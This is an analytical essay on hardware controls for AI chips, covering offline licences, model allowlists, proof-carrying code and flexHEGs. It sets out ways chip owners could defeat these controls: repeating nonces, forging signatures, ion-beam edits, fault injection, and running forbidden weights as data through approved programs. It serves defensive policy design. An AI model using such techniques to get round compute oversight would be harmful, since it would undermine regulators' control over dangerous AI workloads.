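In the theorem, G counts the licences that the block accepted. Two further conditions are necessary to guarantee that the chip does no more than the regulator approved. No licence may count twice, which depends on the nonces never repeating, and every accepted licence must come from the regulator, which depends on the signature.

The nonce condition depends on physics as well as logic. A block would get its randomness from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing jitters unpredictably. An owner who controls the chip's voltage and temperature might make the jitter more predictable and so cause an old nonce to repeat. Petrie suggests combining several random sources. He also describes a version that needs no randomness, in which the nonce is the block's identity plus a counter stored in fuses. In that version, daily licences for five years would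 need about 2,000 fuses per block.

Cryptographers assume that someone without the private key can't produce a valid signature on a new message in any reasonable time, even after seeing many signed messages. A proof about the circuit can show that the block checks signatures correctly, but not that this assumption is true. If the assumption is false, an attacker can forge licences that the block accepts even though it works as designed.

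In ECDSA, the private key is a large number k. The public key is the point on an elliptic curve reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. Working back from the public key to k seems infeasible on an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could do it with Shor's algorithm. The public key sits in every chip and needs no protection, so an attacker would have plenty of time. Thousands of blocks wouldn't help, because anyone who recovered k could sign licences for all of them.

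In December 2026 it became less clear that an attacker would need a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not identify the algorithms. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had already told operators of classified networks to remove several cryptographic methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA's guidance doesn't say anyone has broken them. But in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) notes that the guidance targets 256-bit elliptic curves while accepting a larger curve as a stopgap. He infers that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, even against ordinary computers.

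This is a well-reasoned inference. Petrie doesn't specify a curve, but 256 bits is the usual size, and a larger curve would need a larger circuit. Wiring a 256-bit ECDSA key into millions of chips would be unwise until the facts are public.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that this statement seems to cover only research Anthropic had published, not the secret findings. Anthropic and OpenAI addressed this two days later, saying that their findings don't affect the standards.

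The signature standard ML-DSA would suit a security block but take more room. Its signatures are at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for 256-bit ECDSA, so a set of licences for 10,000 blocks would grow from 640 kB to about 24 MB. That is easy to deliver once a day, but the blocks would need more memory and the estimate of 0.5% would no longer apply.

Designers would have to choose the key and algorithm early if these are wired into the chip, because nobody can change them once it is finished. The US government has set a 2031 deadline for moving the signatures on its most important systems to post-quantum methods, according to Matishak and Martin, and accelerators designed now may still be in use then. With the firmware version of licensing, an update could replace both the key and the algorithm.

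Attackers might also steal the private key. Petrie recommends splitting the signing power among several parties, so that no single theft is enough to forge a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, no chip could ever get another licence, so the authority needs backups in several places, all of which it must guard.

### Blocks with different weaknesses

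Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip in case an algorithm is broken. An attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures would then unlock only the ECDSA blocks, and the others would still stop the chip.

| Kind of block | What it stores | How an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | The authority's public key | Forge signatures or steal the private key |
| Post-quantum signature | The authority's public key | Find a flaw in a newer algorithm or steal the private key |
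| AES-256 | A secret key shared with the authority | Extract the key from the block |
| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits shared with the authority | Extract the bits, or collect enough of them from old licences |

The AES-256 blocks and the blocks without cryptography hold secrets that an owner might extract, so each of them should have its own.

The block without cryptography works like a very long list of passwords. Its nonce selects 50 of the 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence has to contain them. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits to the owner, who may know half of the secret bits after 100 licences, or roughly five years. Petrie reasons that a typical nonce would then select 25 bits the owner doesn't know. Guessing them would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one guess a second.

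That estimate is too optimistic, because an attacker can keep asking for new nonces until one is favourable. Each requested bit is known with probability 1/2, and the attacker guesses an unknown bit correctly half the time, so each answer is right with probability 3/4. All 50 are right with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. Even with a one-second delay for generating each nonce and another for checking each licence, the attack would take about six weeks on average, and the attacker could run it on every block at once.

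The repair takes few resources. If the block stored 20,000 bits and requested 100 at a time, the same attack would take about 200,000 years.

### Computation that avoids the blocks

The allowance theorem limits how often a block does its own small job. It limits the chip's total computation only if the chip can't do useful work without the blocks. Petrie would have auditors inspect the layout to confirm that every data path passes through several blocks.

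Software could do part of this audit by treating the chip as a network of connections, deleting the security blocks from that network, and checking whether data can still get from the chip's memory to its outputs. This simple search remains practical for very large circuits.

But that check alone is too weak. If the blocks control only the routes in and out of a group of arithmetic units, the owner could load some data, let the units work on it for billions of cycles, and then send out the result. The blocks would count a few transfers and miss almost all the computation. To prevent this, the designers would have to show that deleting the blocks leaves no loop through an arithmetic unit, so that repeated work keeps using up the allowance. This restates the claim of complete mediation in a form that someone could check on a finished design.

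The count also doesn't record which model the chip is running, so a week's allowance works equally well for an approved model and a forbidden one. Petrie mentions licences for specific model weights as future work, but his blocks have access only to the operations they perform and would need a trustworthy way to identify the weights.

### Rohlf's objections

Before Petrie published the block design, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) criticised the proposals from RAND and the Center for a New American Security. He compared the proposals to copy protection on films and games, where the person holding the device is also the attacker.

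He argued that such a control must be almost perfect to have lasting value. A state would steal the source code, search the firmware for flaws and spend far more than anyone spends on breaking into iPhones. Patching would be difficult because the adversary would have the chips. He added that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, which it would not do if one memory bug let an attacker take over every chip.

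Formal verification is a good answer to part of Rohlf's objection. His example of an attack that takes little effort exploits a memory error, a kind of flaw that even modest proofs rule out. Checking licences in a hardware block with no software would remove much of what he expects attackers to search. Redundancy doesn't protect against design flaws, since 10,000 copies of a faulty circuit all have the same fault.

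Redundancy is more useful against physical attacks, which proofs about the circuit don't cover. An attacker can rewire a chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material on a tiny scale. Petrie points out that the common type can't resolve the smallest features of leading chips. Even with a better tool that could disable one block a minute, an attacker would need about a week for a chip with 10,000 blocks, and about 190 years of machine time for 10,000 such chips. Petrie's main aim is to stop an organisation with around a billion dollars from covertly unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and the machine time required would be a serious obstacle.

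He also expects a failed edit to ruin the chip's results. That is less certain, because manufacturers sell GPUs with some faulty units switched off. An attacker might do the same with the units around a failed edit and use the rest.

Fault injection poses a different problem, because one disturbance of the power supply can affect many blocks at once. Petrie proposes that the blocks make their checks at random times, so that one well-timed disturbance can't disrupt them all. Designers should also limit the allowance a licence can grant. Without a limit, an attacker who gets a block to skip a single signature check can forge a licence with any allowance. With a built-in maximum of one day, the attacker would have to repeat the attack on thousands of blocks every day.

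Rohlf's remaining objection is that the control offers no protection at all unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it, because an adversary will use the others. That is too strong, since a control on the best chips still makes large-scale training slower and more expensive, but no proof can solve the problem of incomplete coverage. Petrie accepts that new chips take years to displace old ones. He cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older chips would provide only about 8% of the total after three years, though a determined buyer could still collect them. Accelerators from manufacturers outside the scheme, including Chinese ones, would remain unrestricted.

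### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a law that would require security mechanisms on AI chips, but it is much less ambitious than offline licensing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a prohibited destination.

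The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and would include periodic on-site audits. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean "unannounced", so a smuggler could prepare for the auditors. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, attestations by the company, and signals that a chip sends when it comes online.

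Within the same year, Commerce would have to make a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including cases of attempted tampering. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and could then choose to require them within another two years.

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act among its measures.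 The Act's final wording may differ from the March version.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course do it. He said this in an interview with MIT Technology Review, as summarized by Newsroom America. The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation, so the only evidence is Foster's recollection. Still, location signals require far less of a chip than 10,000 security blocks would.

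Formal verification could help with the location signals. In one common approach, a server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A proof could show that the firmware signs each reply correctly and never reveals the private key through software. But the key also has to stay secret from an owner with laboratory equipment. If Commerce accepted audits instead of location signals, the firmware wouldn't have to change.

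The Act is about where chips go, and its tracking requirements address smuggling. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believes smuggling is happening. A chip that stays with its approved buyer would comply whatever model it ran. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to offline licensing, though the owner would still choose which model to run.

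## Lists of permitted models and proofs of permitted behaviour

A chip with a valid licence runs whatever model its owner loads. To enforce the rule "only approved models run", the chip would also have to distinguish between models, and somebody would have to state the rule precisely enough to prove that the chip follows it.

The simplest version uses an allowlist. For each approved model, an authority computes a cryptographic hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, of the weights together with the GPU programs that use them. The authority signs the list of fingerprints, and the chip won't run anything whose fingerprint isn't on it.

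### The allowlist theorem

Let P be the GPU programs on the chip, W the weights, H the hash function and A the set of approved fingerprints. The theorem would be that whenever the arithmetic units are running, H(P, W) is in A.

Firmware could make this true as follows.

1. The owner loads P and W into a region of the chip's memory.
2. The firmware locks the region, so that the host, the copy engines and the GPU programs can't write to it.
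3. The firmware hashes the region and looks for the result in A.
4. If it finds a match, it starts the arithmetic units, which can fetch instructions only from the locked region.
5. Before it unlocks the region, it stops the arithmetic units.

A suitable invariant is that whenever the units are running, the region is locked and its fingerprint is in A. This is true at power-on because the units are off. The firmware starts them only when both conditions hold, and nothing can alter the region until they stop.

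The check takes little time. If a model fills 192 GB of memory and the chip's hash circuits process 100 GB a second, hashing takes about two seconds, which hardly matters for a model that will run for hours.

The firmware has to lock the region (step 2) before hashing it (step 3). Otherwise, the owner would have almost two seconds to overwrite the first gigabytes after the hash circuits had read them. Hashing the memory again every minute wouldn't replace the lock, since the owner could swap the weights just after one check and restore them just before the next.

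Most of the work in the proof would go into the lock. As with the toy meter's count, the proof would need an accurate model of the copy engines and every other route into memory, and it would have to assume that nobody flips bits by physical means. It would also assume that nobody can find two different models with the same fingerprint. If someone could, they might get a harmless model approved and then run a harmful one with the same fingerprint. This is the least worrying assumption, because the best general attack on a sound 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

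A list like this permits only inference. Training changes the weights at every step, which the lock prevents, and the changed weights would no longer match the fingerprint. The authority could approve training programs separately and let them write to the weights, but the proof would then establish only that an approved program produced the new weights. What the model learned depends on the data, and an owner who can choose the data can train an approved model to do almost anything. A limit on the amount of training is easier to state, and the flexHEG proposals include such rules.

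The authority will sometimes want to withdraw approval, for example after someone discovers a dangerous ability in a listed model. An owner could keep using the old list unless the chip has rollback protection for lists as well as firmware. Alternatively, the authority could put the model's fingerprint in a licence that expires, and withdraw approval by declining to renew the licence.

### Hard cases for the list

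The worst case is an approved program that accepts any weights. AI software relies heavily on general routines that multiply any two matrices, and a chip needs some writable memory for inputs and intermediate results. If the list includes such a routine, the owner can put forbidden weights in the writable memory and pass them to the routine as ordinary data. The theorem still holds, because everything in the locked region is on the list.

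More generally, suppose a listed program U can take another program P′ and its weights W′ as part of its input:

U(P′, W′, x) = the result of running P′ with weights W′ on x.

If the list includes a universal interpreter, the owner can use it to run any model. The authority must therefore keep such interpreters off the list, as well as combinations of harmless-looking programs that together do the same thing.

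The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI data centres, offers a partial remedy. It would have accelerators verify signatures on all the code they run, including the programs for individual operations. It also suggests that firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or permit only "fused" GPU programs, which combine several operations into one. The standard aims to stop a compromised host from extracting confidential information, but the same measures would make it harder for an owner to assemble a forbidden model from approved parts.

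A model with a terabyte of weights needs at least six chips with 192 GB each, and none of them can hash the whole model. A hash tree lets each chip check individual blocks of the model instead. The authority divides the weights into one-megabyte blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. A million blocks need about 20 levels, so a chip can confirm that a block belongs to the listed model from 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

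But each chip can verify only its own blocks. The owner might run most of the layers on restricted chips and a retrained final layer on an old, unrestricted one. The owner might also alter the numbers that pass between chips, which would change the model's behaviour without changing any weights. To rule out both, the chips would have to authenticate one another and protect the traffic between them, and the theorem would have to cover the whole cluster.

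Rounding a listed model's weights from 16 bits to 8 changes its fingerprint completely, so the chip won't run the compressed copy even if it behaves almost the same. The authority can fix this by making the compressed copy itself and adding it to the list. A fine-tuned copy, which someone has trained a little further, is harder to deal with because its behaviour may have changed in ways that matter. Approving every model whose weights are close to those of a listed one would be risky, since a small change in the weights may be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

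The list also blocks harmless models that nobody has submitted. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post, proposes GPUs that load only certified models. There is no reliable way yet to judge whether a model is safe, so the GPUs would check for certified "model integrity", meaning that the model is the version its developer released. The post acknowledges that this would block fine-tuning by researchers and hobbyists as well as malicious fine-tuning, and suggests exempting all but dangerously powerful models.

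An exemption for less capable models would probably have to be based on size, because a chip can't measure capability. Suppose models under 20 GB are exempt. An owner could cut a terabyte model into about fifty pieces, load one as a "small model", save its output, and load the next. This would be slow, although processing many requests together would spread the loading time across them. To prevent this, the exemption would also have to limit how programs pass results to one another.

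Finally, an owner can use an approved model for harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in its owner's software can also find them in other people's. The approval may also have been a mistake. The survey *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) notes that a device can correctly restrict itself to approved software and models even if one of them is malicious. The allowlist theorem doesn't address either problem.

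### From a sealed appliance to a general-purpose chip

These cases are much easier to handle on a chip that does only one job. The extreme example is a chip from Taalas, which builds the weights of a single model into the circuit. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts its speed at about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, roughly ten times that of a GPU. Inspectors can check which model such a chip runs by comparing its layout with an approved design, though a buyer who wants a new model needs a new chip.

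*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a slightly more flexible design, a proposed secure weight module that would store a model's weights and do all its computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface for running the model. The aim is to stop people from stealing the weights, but a device with so few functions would also be a good candidate for an allowlist proof.

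Apple already operates something close to a sealed appliance. *Private Cloud Compute* describes Apple's servers that run language models for iPhone and Mac users. The servers can run only code on a list signed by Apple, and they can't compile new code. A security processor loads the list so that nobody can change it while the server is running. Apple protects the integrity of the model files in the same way. It also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, which most data centres depend on.

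Apple's design shows that a strict list is practical for a large inference service. But the list protects users' privacy and doesn't restrict Apple, which chooses what goes on it. Users' devices enforce the list by sending data only to servers whose software is in a public log. That wouldn't stop a company from running a forbidden model on its own data, because the company wouldn't need anything from those devices.

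*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a prototype for smaller devices that receives a model as an encrypted, compiled program and verifies its signature before running it. This is simpler than approving programs and weights separately, and it suits a device that seldom changes its model.

The table shows how the provable rule weakens as the chip becomes more flexible.

| Kind of chip | What a proof could establish | What the owner could still do |
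|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the circuit | The chip runs one particular model | Use that model for harm |
| Sealed inference appliance | Only listed pairs of programs and weights run | Use listed models for harm |
| Accelerator restricted to signed GPU programs | Only listed programs run | Supply other weights as data, unless the programs prevent it |
| General-purpose GPU | The total computation stays within a limit | Run any model within that limit |

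Most of the demand for AI chips is for flexible ones. Developers change their models and GPU programs constantly, so a list that an authority must update each time would slow them down. Some demand for AI chips is for inference on finished models, though, and sealed appliances could serve it.

### Code that carries a proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed replacing the authority's list with mathematical proofs. They called for "provably compliant hardware", including GPUs that would run a program only if it came with a machine-checkable proof that it met a specification. People would write the specification. AI could write both the program and the proof, and a small checker would verify the proof.

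The idea comes from Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted an operating-system kernel to run code from untrusted users at full speed. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the user supplies the code and a proof that it follows the policy.

In the example policy, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has two words, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag isn't zero.

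```
read the tag
if the tag is 0, stop
write a new value to the data word
```

The kernel works backwards through the code to find what must be true for each step to be safe, much as Amazon's team did with weakest preconditions.

- For the last line to be safe, the program must be allowed to write the data word.
- For the last two lines, it must be allowed to write the data word if the tag isn't 0.
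- For all three, it must also be allowed to read the tag.

The policy grants exactly these permissions, so the proof takes only a few steps. If the user deletes the test on the second line, the kernel instead calculates the condition that the program may always write the data word. This doesn't follow from the policy, so the user can't supply a valid proof. Because the kernel calculates the condition from the code it received, a proof for one program can't make it accept a different, unsafe one.

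Necula and Lee tested safety proofs on small programs that filter network traffic. Their simple prover took five to ten seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. The kernel had to check each program's proof only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the program then ran without further safety checks.

An accelerator would check the proof when its owner loads a program. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the system keep a record of the proofs it has checked, so that it needn't check them again. This record is effectively an allowlist, but anyone can add a program to it by supplying a proof, without an authority's approval. The chip would still need the memory lock, or the owner could change the program after the check.

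### Undecidability and supplied proofs

Rice proved that no procedure can classify every program by what it computes. This doesn't rule out the proposal, because the chip only has to check the proof supplied with a program, which always takes a finite number of steps, and it can refuse a program that arrives without one.

A chip that runs only programs proven safe will refuse some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that any sound, checkable set of rules will leave out some safe programs, however long the rules are. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a proof of its safety would also prove the conjecture.

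Undecidability matters less in practice than it sounds. Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program, as long as it has a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. Difficult cases were rare in simulations on 2.2 million random programs, and they mostly arise when someone constructs them on purpose. Someone who wants a program to run can write it so that its safety is easy to prove. Omohundro made the same point in response to critics who raised undecidability.

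An automatic check may reject a safe program that would be accepted with a supplied proof. Linux's eBPF system, for example, lets users load small programs into the kernel after a built-in verifier has examined them. Suppose a program writes u bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then at most 800 − u bytes after them, so it can't write past the end. The verifier tracks only that each length is between 0 and 800, so it rejects the program because the two writes might total 1,600 bytes. With a 33-step, 852-byte proof that u + (800 − u) = 800, the program is accepted.

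But the component that checks such proofs has to be correct. In *Keel* (2026), Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte found 13 bugs in an existing checker for eBPF proofs, which is about 5,000 lines of C. The checker skipped some kinds of proof step altogether. Another bug resembles the toy meter's overflow. The checker used a rule for comparing two products that is valid for ordinary whole numbers but not for fixed-size ones. In 8 bits, for example, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. The researchers used this bug to forge a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any claim, so the checker could have let an unsafe program into the kernel.

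They then built a verified replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs and runs within fixed limits on time and memory. It checks 98.6% of proofs in 12 to 13 microseconds each. Tegmark and Omohundro say that AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and that a checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python. But Keel's proofs connecting the C code to the Lean version run to about 65,000 lines, and AI tools helped write the checker as well as the proofs. This seems acceptable because Lean's own small checker verified the result. Keel is encouraging evidence that a fast, verified proof checker could fit in an accelerator's firmware.

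### No specification of a safe model

Proof-carrying code works well when the policy is about memory. For an AI model M, the natural specification would be that for every prompt x, its output M(x) is not in D, the set of harmful outputs. Nobody knows how to define D. Whether an output is harmful also depends on who receives it, since a defender and an attacker might both want the same list of flaws in a program.

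One could replace D with whatever an automatic classifier C flags as harmful. The specification is then easy to satisfy by running C on every output and withholding anything it flags. A short proof would cover any model, including a malicious one, but it would establish only that C did not flag the released outputs. The theorem would still be true if C missed a harmful output. Nvidia's mining limiter had the same gap between the pattern it detected and the activity it was meant to slow down.

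Two surveys agree that the difficulty is general. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because such properties usually have no mathematical form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave, though it recommends formal verification for AI-written code and for the software that contains AI systems.

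Even with a specification, someone would have to prove that a network with billions of weights meets it. The proof would have to cover every possible prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. He adds that we would learn nothing useful about the real model from proofs that treat its rounded numbers as exact.

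Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. In their plan, networks would discover algorithms, which AI would then turn into ordinary programs with proofs. So if GPUs today ran only programs with a proof of safe behaviour, they could not run any large language model. They also could not train the networks that the plan relies on, unless training had a separate, weaker specification, such as a proof that nothing can leave the data centre until someone has checked it.

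Small-scale results provide some evidence for the plan. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic method converted the network into a Python program, and his team proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that when people wrote only the specification, AI produced both a program and a valid proof in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the more of its knowledge it can write down as code.

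Those percentages come from tasks that began with specifications people could write, so they don't measure how well a network's knowledge can be extracted. Nobody has turned a language model into a verified program of similar ability. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and thinks the networks still used for those tasks will need some other kind of safety work. That looks right for now, although Tegmark's conjecture is about systems more capable than today's.

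Tegmark and Omohundro also argue more generally that only proof can protect people from a very capable adversary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how. In principle this is correct for a fully described computer. But 192 GB of memory alone has about 2 to the power of 1.5 trillion possible states, and the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find or store, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

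### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

The most detailed criticism, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs about symbols don't guarantee safety in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This did not guarantee a safe landing, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

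Dickson then argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful, someone would have to predict the effect of any DNA sequence on the human body. Even with a good model, they would lack detailed enough data about the body to start from. He expects AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Finally, he concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection to establish that the actual machine is the one described in the proof.

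A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked proposals nobody made. For instance, proving that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. The objection is fair for the DNA example, but Tegmark and Omohundro did write that synthesis machines would not operate "without a proof of safety", which suggests a broader proof than one covering only known pathogens.

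Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that the laws of physics that govern everyday life are completely known, and that engineers already have precise models built on them. He also argued that a proof doesn't have to simulate a system moment by moment. For example, the energy of an ideal spring stays constant, which limits how far it can stretch. He expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, citing forecasts that it would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. He described his main aim as securing infrastructure, including the chips that AI runs on, against attack by AI, which is a narrower aim than the one in the 2023 paper.

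The constant energy of a spring works much like the invariant in the toy meter, and it is a good counterexample to the claim that proofs need full simulations. It helps less with neural networks, because nobody knows a comparable invariant that would guarantee safe behaviour. The argument from physics is less persuasive, because a chip designer who wants to resist fault injection needs to know what a particular circuit does when its voltage drops for a nanosecond, and fundamental laws don't provide that in a usable form.

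The xv6 and Keel projects support Omohundro's view of the resources that proofs require. With AI agents, the xv6 proof took few resources to produce, and AI tools did much of the work on Keel. But Dickson had also expected progress on proofs, and his doubts about specifications have held up so far. Both projects began with properties that people already knew how to state.

Much of Dickson's criticism doesn't apply to execution restrictions. Whether a fingerprint is on a list is a fact about numbers in a chip, so proving it requires no model of the human body. His last objection does apply in full, because inspectors have to establish that the chip matches the design in the proof, and the methods for this are slow and often destructive.

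### Properties a chip could demand today

Tegmark and Omohundro say that provable safety can start with things that are easy to specify. Their suggestions for AI hardware include programs that expire on a certain date, chips that work only in certain places, and GPUs that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. None of these depends on what a model has learned. The token requirement is close to Petrie's offline licensing.

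A chip could also require proofs of simple mathematical properties. *Mathematical Foundations for Peer-to-Peer Lattice Computation* (2026) proposes a loader on the chip that would accept a program only with a proof about the operation it uses to combine partial results. The proof must show that the order and grouping of the results don't matter, and that combining a result with zero leaves it unchanged. Addition of whole numbers meets these conditions. Subtraction doesn't, because 5 − 3 and 3 − 5 are different. Addition of the rounded numbers that AI models use also fails, because the rounding can depend on the grouping. A definition of harmlessness is a long way off, given how much care even these simple properties need.

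*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, whose proposed changes to a shared system would take effect only after supporting evidence had been checked. Its Lean proof covers an abstract design but not yet a working implementation.

Proof-carrying code could be most useful as a supplement to the allowlist, whose worst problem is programs that accept weights as data. The authority could publish a policy that programs may read weights only from locked memory, instead of approving each GPU program by hand. This policy restricts memory access, like the one in Necula and Lee's example. Developers could change their programs as often as they liked by attaching a new proof to each version.

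The policy would need to handle attention carefully. Attention is the step in which a language model relates parts of a text to one another. Most of a model's matrix multiplications combine data with stored weights, but attention multiplies two matrices that the model has just computed from its input. If the policy allowed this without further checks, an owner could supply forbidden weights as one of the two matrices. The proof would have to show that both matrices came from earlier steps of the same listed model, which means tracking data through the whole sequence of GPU programs. That is harder than checking individual memory accesses, but it doesn't require anyone to define what a safe model is.

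## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would give each accelerator a small general-purpose processor that could check many kinds of rule and accept new ones later. A licence checker only counts and an allowlist only compares fingerprints, so each can enforce just one kind of rule. Davidad came up with the flexHEG concept, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it into a design for agreements between rival states.

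The small processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It reads the data and instructions that pass through and checks them against the agreed rules. It can then block the work or sign a certificate for the owner to show to others. A certificate might state that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and reveal nothing else about it. Ideally the guarantee processor would be open-source and much simpler than the accelerator, so that each country could inspect it.

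A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If the enclosure is tamper-evident, inspectors can see that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also erases the chips' secret keys when opened and may destroy the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider tamper evidence sufficient if the owner only has to prove what the chips have done. A restriction on future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner willing to break the rules openly doesn't mind leaving traces.

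Davidad sets out what the authority and the owner should each be able to demand. The authority needs limits that the owner can't escape, even with secret help from a foreign government, and a chip that someone cuts open should stop working permanently. The owner needs to know that no future update can turn the device into a tool for covert surveillance, and that it will refuse work only under published policies. Davidad also wants every function to work on a link that lets data in but not out. For example, a chip could work out its location from signed satellite signals without sending anything.

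A proof would need two theorems to satisfy both the authority and the owner. The first, for the authority, is that only permitted work runs. The second, for the owner, is that permitted work always runs and that no information leaves without the owner's consent.

### Four routes and their delays

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions to accelerators.

| Route | Security against the owner | Time to deploy |
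|---|---|---|
| New hardware in the chip or on its board | Strongest, because signals inside a chip are hard to alter | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Extra hardware fitted to finished accelerators | Weaker, because the owner may detach it or feed it false data | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| New firmware for processors already on the accelerator | Depends on the existing secure boot and its resistance to voltage attacks | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
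| Software on the host computer | Weakest, and the owner can simply run other software | Shortest |

The firmware route could use the control processors already in Nvidia's GPUs, but Nvidia would have to sign the firmware. The software route would use confidential computing to produce a signed record of what ran. That record would provide evidence but wouldn't restrict what the owner runs.

The estimate for integrated hardware is the sum of two periods. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs. After the new chips went on sale, older ones would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Together, the two periods total 3.7 to 7.9 years.

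The first period is very uncertain, since Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. The second is based on the estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, which would leave the older chips with 4% to 10% of the total by then. If growth slowed, the older chips would matter for longer.

If manufacturers all began work in December 2026, the new hardware would replace existing chips in frontier AI development between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data-centre construction. Integrated hardware can't meet that date now, so the faster routes deserve most of the attention.

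### The interlock

A retrofitted guarantee processor could sit in a spare expansion slot and read the accelerator's memory. But the readings would pass through other components, where a capable owner might forge them. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The owner can't keep data from the interlock without also keeping it from the accelerator. The interlock can also encrypt whatever leaves the accelerator, so that only approved devices can read it. Inspectors can then treat the accelerator as a black box and don't need to trust its proprietary circuits.

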